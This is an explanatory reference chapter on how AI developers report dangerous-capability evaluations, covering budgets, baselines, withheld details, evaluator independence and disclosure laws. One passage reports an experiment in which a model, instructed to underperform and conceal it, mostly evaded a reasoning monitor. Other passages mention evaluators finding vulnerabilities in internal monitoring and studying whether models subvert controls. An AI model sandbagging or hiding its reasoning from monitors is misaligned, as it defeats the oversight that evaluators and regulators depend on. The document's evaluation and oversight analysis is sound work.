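The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 indicator compares eight developers on biological and chemical risk, cyber risk, automated AI research, and scheming or misalignment. For each area, it records what each developer tested, how they classified the risk, and which details they gave about elicitation, baselines and scoring.

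Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published something in all four areas. xAI had done so in three and Meta in two, although Meta did not describe the methods it used for its biological and chemical tests. The indicator lists no tests in any area for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, apart from a note that Z.ai ran its final safety tests on the released version of its model.

An entry for baselines in the indicator shows that a developer disclosed them, but not whether both sides had equal time or tokens, so a reader can't tell from it whether the test was fair. The indicator can also overstate what a developer disclosed. It lists human and expert baselines for Gemini 2.5 Pro's biological and chemical tests, but Reed and colleagues found no expert scores beside the benchmark results. The Institute may have counted the experts who assessed Gemini's answers to open-ended questions. The earlier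 edition, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), also rated the level of detail, giving Anthropic's biological and chemical reporting "high" and Google's "moderate".

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these reviews, so the reports they cover have been superseded.

### Biology tests in the GPT-6 Astra report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) fills several of the gaps in the o3 report. It uses SecureBio's harder format for the virology test. It also gives a numerical threshold for each of the four biology tests that OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI bases three of the thresholds on the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the fourth on the experts' most common answers.

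| Test | Questions | Experts | Threshold | Astra, refusals count as failures | Astra, refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | not given | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two of the four thresholds if refusals count as failures and three if they count as successes. OpenAI counts them as successes, which gives an upper bound. On the tacit-knowledge test, the scores imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Without the refused questions, Astra scores 86%, which is still above the threshold, so OpenAI's verdict on that test doesn't depend on assuming that Astra would have answered every refused question correctly.

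OpenAI and SecureBio, an outside evaluator, also treat refusals differently, which makes their results harder to compare. SecureBio reports that Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test, counting only the questions Astra answered. OpenAI's figures would give about 60% if scored the same way. SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint, which may account for the remaining difference.

Some of the thresholds are less precise than they look. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile falls between the third- and fourth-highest scores, so one expert having an unusually good or bad day could move it. OpenAI's description of the virology baseline also omits the experts' time limit and tools, which STREAM calls for.

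OpenAI also gives few details about elicitation. It writes that it tried various kinds of prompting and scaffolding "where relevant" and treats the results as lower bounds, but it doesn't list the configurations it tried for each biology test. It estimates running costs from how its models behave in normal use and from offline simulations, so these estimates don't show what the tests cost.

OpenAI is more open about which model version it tested. For tests of whether Astra could help experts create new biological threats, it gives results from a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse. On a protein test, this version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, and OpenAI used the higher score. Readers can see from the two published scores that removing refusals didn't always raise performance.

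OpenAI also discloses a reason to doubt low scores in general. When researchers told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model chose to underperform in secret. The researchers had ordered this behaviour, so the result doesn't suggest that Astra underperformed on the biology tests.

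### One cyber test in two reports

A small comparison made for this reference shows how differently developers can present the same cyber test. It covers GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, but not Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's models. The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 869 known software flaws that a model must turn into working attacks.

OpenAI plots Astra's success rate against the number of output tokens, next to the curve for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can compare the two models at the same number of tokens. The test had a token cap but no time limit. The models worked offline, and an AI judge checked that each attack used the intended flaw. In its description of the test, OpenAI doesn't give the size of the token cap or say whether Astra's refusals were active. The only baseline is another AI model.

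Anthropic reports results for Opus 5 by time. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, says they show the model close to Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, with strong results at two hours but lower ones than Mythos 5 at six. The two-hour scores alone would not have shown the later gap.

Readers can't plot Astra and Opus 5 on one curve without knowing how quickly Opus 5 produced tokens. At 50 tokens per second, a model writes 360,000 tokens in two hours and about 1.1 million in six. At half that speed, or if it spends half its time waiting for tools, it writes half as many. OpenAI's counts include only output tokens, so they aren't comparable with AISI's 50-million-token limit, which also includes the text a model reads.

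The result at six hours is also relevant to Anthropic's safety argument for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) bases that argument partly on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but the conclusion then depends on a comparison between models, and the result of that comparison can change with the budget.

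OpenAI gives budgets in another form for tests in which Astra looked for unknown flaws in real software. Astra first broke into a browser after 29 hours, using the standard Codex harness and up to 64 subagents. If all 64 had worked the whole time, they would have used 1,856 agent-hours. OpenAI gives no token count or cost for this result, so readers can't estimate what an attacker would have to spend. It does disclose that this build of the browser lacked some standard protections, and that Astra needed another 12 hours to attack the official release.

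The most useful cost figure in the report comes from an outside evaluator, Irregular, which estimated that Astra's cost per success was about a third of Sol's, assuming the same price per token. This lets readers compare the models, but they would also need a dollar figure to judge whether the attacks are affordable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* separately confirms the main result OpenAI quotes, that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on one suite and Sol solved 34.

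Google DeepMind has an even stronger reason to publish cost per success. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the company's cyber risk modelling as focused on how far a model could reduce the cost of serious attacks. The company's threshold classifications are too coarse to show such a reduction. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already crossed a cyber alert threshold without reaching the critical level, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* classifies that model the same way. A reader with only these two classifications would see no progress, even if the newer model was much closer to the critical level.

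### Corrections after publication

Even a stated budget may be wrong. Anthropic corrected one test's "1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone who had set up a matched-budget baseline from the first version would have given the other model too few tokens. Anthropic also corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark, from "max" to "high", in the change log of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on the HealthBench medical test after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation.

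Model names can change too. Google renamed the model it had called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and gave the old name to a later version, according to a footnote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card. Someone who looked up an earlier result by name could easily attribute it to the wrong model. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) uses two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for two configurations of a single model. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a difference between their scores in those areas may reflect the safeguards more than any difference in ability.

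The developers deserve credit for these corrections, because a dated change log lets readers see which results have changed. Readers who cite a score should record the date of the report it came from.

### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made to governments about publishing safety information. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told the magazine on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published one. It did publish reports on later versions, including the one from 27 June that Reed and colleagues scored.

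If Google's account is accurate, it tested the model but did not publish the results on time. Its staff could have used the results to decide whether to release the model, although nobody outside Google could check that decision. A developer that hasn't tested its model has no results to act on, so its safeguards may not match the model's capabilities.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer failed to test or failed to publish its tests. The Future of Life Institute marked DeepSeek and Alibaba "Not Mentioned" because it found no published tests, but either company could have tested privately. Meta, by contrast, said it had run biological and chemical tests on Llama 4 but disclosed no methods, so readers have only its word that it tested.

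A late report may not show whether the developer tested the model before release, because the developer can publish tests run after launch in the same format. To show that it had the results when it decided to release the model, the developer would need to give the test dates and the exact version tested.

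## What is withheld, and who decides

Developers also leave details out of published reports on purpose, usually because the details could help someone misuse a model, let test answers get into training data, expose a security flaw or reveal commercial secrets. These can all be good reasons to withhold part of a test, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the inference budget or the baseline, which readers need to interpret the score.

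### Four reasons for secrecy

Tests of dangerous knowledge can be dangerous to publish. ISED points out that some of these tests contain detailed questions and answers about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and that a full account of successful jailbreaks would give the public a step-by-step guide. An evaluator can withhold all of this and still report that the model had 50 million tokens per attempt and that experts scored 31%.

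Cost per success is a harder case. If a report puts the cost of a serious attack at $150, people who had assumed it was out of reach might try it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, an industry brief, calls this risk an "attention hazard". But withholding the cost achieves little if the report gives the success rate and the tokens used, because anyone can calculate it from a released model's public token price. A developer with this concern could delay publishing all three figures until it has added safeguards.

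Contamination is a reason to withhold test questions. Developers can use published questions to generate similar training data, so ISED says evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially. NIST now runs a programme in which developers can submit models for testing on data they can't access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Publishing budgets and baselines can't contaminate a test because they contain no answers.

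Contamination can also be a reason to withhold results for individual tasks. SecureBio reports only summary statistics so that developers can't identify particular tasks and optimise for them. An evaluator that does this could still show whether a model's successes are concentrated on a few tasks by publishing how many tasks the model solved in none, one, two or more of its attempts.

Unfixed security flaws justify secrecy only for a time. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that evaluators could share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Until then, testers can report, for example, that two experts took 40 hours to defeat a safeguard, without describing the method.

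Commercial secrecy is the best argument for hiding a budget, but it applies more to training than to testing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. A rival could use training compute to estimate how much a company invests and how efficiently it trains. The token limit in a test reveals much less, because customers can set their own limits on a released model and see what a run costs. Even comparing equally trained models doesn't require disclosing the total, since a developer could state that a filtered model and its control used the same training compute to within 1% and keep the amount private.

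In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. It didn't say which reason applied to which detail. The distinction matters because a commercial secret usually loses value as a model ages, while instructions for misuse may not.

OpenAI also said it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on disclosure. But outside testing of GPT-4 was limited. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI said that the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's risky capabilities.

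### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum divides information from biology evaluations into three tiers. Tier 1 is for the public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. Tier 3 is for those directly responsible for safeguarding against the risk, such as the model's developer and, when appropriate, government agencies. An asterisk marks items that may move to a different tier depending on the result.

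| Tier | Item | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research question | What the evaluation investigates |
| 1 | Scientific domain | Biology, and possibly a broad sub-domain such as virology |
| 1 | High-level methods | Type of test, general content and one redacted example question |
| 1 | Public benchmark methods | Full methods |
| 1 | Participant profile | Expertise in biology and experience with the AI |
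| 1 | Models tested* | Names, unless this would draw attention to an especially vulnerable model |
| 1 | Task examples* | Examples with no hazardous information |
| 1 | Analysis methodology* | How the evaluator calculated the results |
| 1 | Key findings* | Accuracy, general risk level and human performance |
| 1 | Public benchmark results | Full results |
| 1 | Study limitations | For example, low statistical power or biased data |
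| 2 | Full threat models* | Detailed accounts of how an attack could happen |
| 2 | In-depth methods | Detailed research design, including sensitive or proprietary test material |
| 2 | Detailed interpretation* | What the results imply about risk |
| 2 | Model enhancements* | Scaffolding, fine-tuning and other elicitation |
| 3 | Specific vulnerabilities* | How to exploit a particular model |
| 3 | Training data | Data used to make a model better at a biology benchmark |
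| 3 | Private datasets | Unpublished test questions and similar material |

The human baseline is in the public tier because the Frontier Model Forum thinks publishing it would probably not increase the risk. The inference budget isn't in any tier, so a developer could treat it as part of the high-level methods and publish it, or as part of the in-depth methods and share it only with trusted networks.

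The Frontier Model Forum puts model enhancements in Tier 2, which conflicts with the calls in STREAM and OpenAI's playbook to publish elicitation details. The Forum acknowledges the disagreement in a footnote, saying that many experts favoured public disclosure but there was not enough consensus to include it in Tier 1.

The same footnote suggests that developers compromise by publishing general principles of elicitation, such as giving the model tools, and the number of hours they spent on it. This would disclose part of the tuning budget and might satisfy STREAM's minimum, which requires only a brief description. But readers still couldn't tell whether developers had used those hours well.

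How much to publish can also depend on the result. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since outsiders need to check that claim and the details are less likely to be harmful. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer may keep most details private and publish only the overall level of risk. But low scores can come from poor elicitation, so a developer who wrongly concludes that a model lacks a capability might publish test details that someone else could use to bring it out.

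ISED also divides disclosure into three levels, but by audience. The public should get enough information to understand the results. Trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organisations, can receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need everything, including vulnerabilities, to fix their models.

ISED maximises transparency by default, while the Frontier Model Forum shares information more widely only when it is highly confident that doing so is safe. An evaluator unsure whether a detail is dangerous would therefore lean towards publishing it under ISED's approach and withholding it under the Forum's. Governments haven't settled the debate either, and AISI's summary of a discussion among evaluators describes what evaluators should share as an open question.

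Developers don't always belong in the most trusted group. They need to know about vulnerabilities, but they are the people most able to train on test questions. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private, and for other tasks it withholds the solutions from the companies whose models it tests.

### The strongest case for secrecy

Details that are harmless separately may be useful to an attacker together. Suppose a report names a model, the area of virology tested, the tools in the harness and the kind of fine-tuning that raised its score from 40% to 65%. None of these details explains how to make a weapon, but from all of them an attacker can learn which model to choose and how to make it more helpful. The developer can publish a withheld detail later, but it can't take back a published one. When the possible harm is a pandemic, a developer can reasonably withhold elicitation details that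 would be routine in a report on mathematics.

This argument justifies withholding the prompts, harness code and fine-tuning data. In the example, the developer could still publish both scores, the expert baseline, the token limit and the 200 hours it spent on elicitation. ISED recommends that evaluators who withhold a dataset explain how they made and validated it, and publish metadata and possibly synthetic examples. Metadata might include the number of questions and the share that require practical knowledge. A synthetic example can show the format of the questions, but readers can't tell whether it is as hard as the real ones.

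An independent body could review the real questions in private, inspect the harness and confirm that both models in a comparison had the same budget. But its approval is worth much less if the developer chose the body, limited what it could see and edited its conclusion.

### Who controls what outsiders publish

An outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer can attach conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes these arrangements as bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and says developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports on a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

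The AI Evaluator Forum, a membership group for evaluators, has tried to set common terms in its AEF-1 standard. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, describes how it follows it:

- SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will deploy, and another without safety filters or safety training. If its access is inadequate, it states this publicly.
- It discloses its funding and never accepts payment that depends on the results.
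- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports.
- It discloses its tools, agent scaffolds and other settings, and the period in which it had access.
- Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they can't redact results to hide poor performance. SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

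SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when disclosure is appropriate, so that the developer can't present SecureBio's findings out of context. It also commits to publishing corrections.

The weakest point is the exception for business information. A developer might claim that the cost of a run is confidential, even though withholding it makes the result hard to interpret. SecureBio's list of disclosures doesn't specifically mention token limits or human baselines, so an evaluator could follow the list without reporting either.

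A statement about whether important evidence was redacted gives readers useful protection. At the start of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that it redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they know that it considered whether the missing evidence mattered.

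### Who pays

Evaluators can also have a financial reason to please a developer. In January 2025 a dispute arose over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark made by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could access most of the problems and solutions, but many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until around the time OpenAI announced o3, a model OpenAI had tested on the benchmark.

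Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that a held-out set would allow an independent check. A confidentiality clause had kept the conflict of interest secret, so readers had no reason to ask for that check. The conflict doesn't prove that OpenAI's score was inflated.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. Evaluators would depend less on any one developer but would still depend on the industry, especially if the companies controlled who received the grants.

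### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed audits in which independent experts would use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, security and decision-making. They could see training processes and compute allocation, for example by sending a few team members to read sensitive documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

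The proposal has four assurance levels. Level 1 is the best of current practice and would be the baseline for frontier AI. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access to private information and relies less on the company's own statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

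The public could receive a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full one. Readers of the public version would know the level of assurance even if the evidence was secret. Findings would lapse when their assumptions no longer held, such as after a major change to the model.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and the industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" could revoke accreditation. They also warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise.

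Some of the proposal's supporters could benefit from it. The co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already assess frontier models. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, the lead author, founded an institute to promote such audits after leaving OpenAI. The Decoder lists the AI Underwriting Company among the institute's funders, and two co-authors work there. The paper discloses these affiliations, which don't invalidate its argument but are a reason for people outside the evaluation business to help set the rules.

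### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which began earlier in development. A model can cause harm while a company uses it internally, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring, which outsiders can't see if they only test the model.

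Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position with some evaluators appeared to have changed. It told Reuters that its previous evaluators control their own methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve the full text.

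The companies also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This could protect trade secrets, but it would make it harder for one team to compare unreleased models from different companies under equal conditions.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Accenture, raised questions about independence. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing significant commercial ties of this kind.

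On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. On 20 October and 5 November METR published outside reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders can therefore publish unwelcome findings under at least some of these arrangements.

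Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which could make it harder for evaluators to learn about problems that don't appear in documents.

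OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

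OpenAI keeps significant control over what Apollo can examine and publish. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI limits access to agreed claims, models and periods, and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of the publication rules. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

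Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something, but it can't always show them the evidence. The AI blogger Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The agreed limits support his argument, since OpenAI says assessors get access to "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use.

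OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they may do little to clarify the capability scores in its model reports. An embedded evaluator could help clarify those scores by confirming that two models had equal budgets, or that an elicitation effort was serious, even if the developer wouldn't publish the details. The developer would have to include those claims in the evaluator's scope.

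## Laws and voluntary commitments on disclosure

Outside evaluators mostly rely on agreements with developers, but laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois now require developers of the most capable models to report some information about their safety testing. In the EU, developers send most of the detail to a regulator, while the three states rely mainly on public summaries. The transparency provisions of the EU's Code of Practice and of the California and New York laws do not explicitly require developers to publish an inference budget or a matched-budget baseline, and published summaries of the Illinois law mention no such requirement.

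| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Developers covered | Signatories with "systemic risk" models, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Above 10^26 training operations; risk summaries only from those with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Mainly those with revenue over $500 million |
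| Evaluation content | Results, methods, scoring, elicitation and samples | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement | Same as California | Summaries of risk assessments, plus annual independent audits |
| Audience | AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | Public | Public | Public; audit reports also go to state officials |
| Permitted redactions | For the AI Office, only what national security law requires; for the public, security and commercial details | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal requirements | Same as California | "Appropriate" redactions in published audit reports |
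| Enforcement | European Commission | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | Civil penalties | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### The EU's confidential reports

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign must meet the Act's requirements by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

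Signatories must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a "Safety and Security Model Report" by the time they put a model on the market. This report is separate from the model report a developer publishes. The full text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the report to include every evaluation result relevant to systemic risk. Signatories must explain how they ran and scored each test and how they elicited the model's capabilities. They must compare the scores with human baselines where applicable, and across model versions and test settings. They must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when fully elicited. Bowen and colleagues want developers to publish a similar pair of results.

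The AI Office also receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more. Five samples can easily miss rare problems. If a model cheated in 5% of its attempts, five random transcripts would have a 23% chance of including a case, while 50 would have a 92% chance.

The public may see much less than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. A signatory could therefore give the AI Office a full account of its elicitation and tell the public only that the model fell below a risk threshold.

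On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, for example by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall. To use this power well, it needs staff who can spot a weak evaluation. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended expanding the Commission's AI Safety unit to 100 people. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

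### What Appendix 3 requires

Appendix 3 of the Code covers the rigour of evaluations as well as disclosure. It requires evaluations to have internal validity (accurate results within the test), external validity (results that are a good guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility.

The Code's glossary gives examples of how to show each of these. For internal validity, the examples include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, close inspection of transcripts and disclosure of "environmental parameters". For reproducibility, a signatory might have an independent group repeat the test, or securely give the AI Office its data, code and elicitation techniques. A token limit could count as an environmental parameter, but the Code doesn't say so, and disclosing these parameters is only one of several suggested forms of evidence.

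The section on elicitation comes closer to regulating the inference budget. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to minimise the risk of missing a capability, and the Code's examples include adapting "test-time compute", the computing a model uses while it works on a task. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do and how people are likely to use the model. If a plausible attacker could use 50 million tokens per attempt, a signatory that stopped at 2 million would struggle to show it had met this standard.

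The Code also requires "adequate compute budgets" for evaluation teams, including enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. It treats 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations. Signatories must describe the resources they gave their teams, so the AI Office may learn the total compute budget. The Office couldn't tell from that total whether each task got one long attempt or 25 short ones, which can give very different scores.

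Another provision covers changes in a model's capabilities after release. A signatory must update its report to the AI Office if an increase in inference compute materially changes what the model can do and this undermines the signatory's case that the risks are acceptable.

The absence of a matched-budget rule matters most for an exemption that lets a signatory skip the independent external evaluation and the public summary if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the safety chapter was published or have completed the full risk assessment process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from a negligible margin or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.

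The Code calls for a safety margin to cover measurement error in this comparison, but it doesn't explicitly require equal budgets. If the reference model scored 30% with 50 million tokens and the new model scored 30% with 10 million, the new model could be considerably more capable. A regulator could object that such a test wasn't rigorous, but an explicit requirement for equal budgets would settle the matter before the signatory ran the test.

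### External evaluators under the Code

Signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model before release unless the exemption applies or they searched early and found no one qualified. The Code defines "independent" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Signatories must give these evaluators adequate access, time and computing resources, and attach any available evaluator reports to the report they send to the AI Office. Confidentiality agreements still apply, but the evaluators must keep control over publishing their findings.

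After release, unless the exemption applies, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against these evaluators for publishing if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. A signatory's vulnerability disclosure policy can delay publication for at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the findings would materially increase the risk. This protection is firmer than the editorial terms Reuters described in negotiations over embedded evaluators, though it applies to testing after release.

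### California's public summaries

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) doesn't specifically mention the computing used to train a teacher model, though Casper and colleagues would count it.

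Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, by the time it releases the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can include all of this in a system card. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

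Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reporting with the EU's disclosure to regulators. But California's law doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. It encourages but doesn't require developers to follow or exceed industry best practices for disclosure, so meeting the STREAM standard, for example, is optional.

A developer with the 5% result from the earlier example might satisfy the law by writing that it had tested the model's cyber skills and found them below its capability threshold. The developer wouldn't necessarily have to report the score, the number of attempts or the token limit. It could also name an outside evaluator without saying who paid the evaluator or what access the evaluator had.

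Large developers must separately send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. The law also protects employees responsible for critical safety risks if they report certain dangers or violations, which may help officials learn about failures that a published summary leaves out.

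### New York's narrower final law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions and transparency duties, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), are nearly identical to California's. But New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle risk, while California requires only that they describe their approach. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

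An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office, which will publish a list of those that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). Failing to file, or to correct false information, can cost $1,000 a day. Sources disagree about the penalties for other violations. BillTrack50 (2026) gives up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives up to $1 million per violation.

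The amended act includes a section on rulemaking authority. If that authority extends to the contents of transparency reports, the office could specify what an evaluation summary must contain without a new law. It could start by requiring the token limit and the number of attempts, which developers already know.

### Illinois's independent audits

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, follows the same model but also requires annual independent third-party audits. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls it the first state law to require such audits. The law takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says large developers don't have to have a safety framework or undergo audits until 1 January 2028.

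Illinois requires developers to keep unredacted audit reports for as long as they deploy a model and for five years afterward, and to publish redacted versions, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). Copies also go to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) reports that the emergency management agency also receives regular summaries of risks from internal use.

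Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes these as compliance audits. An auditor would check whether a developer had done what its framework and the law require, which is different from judging whether its evaluations were good. If the developer had promised "state-of-the-art elicitation" in its framework, the auditor would have to decide whether 2 million tokens per attempt was enough. If it had promised only to "conduct cyber evaluations", it might pass after running one weak test.

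### Omissions that need no redaction

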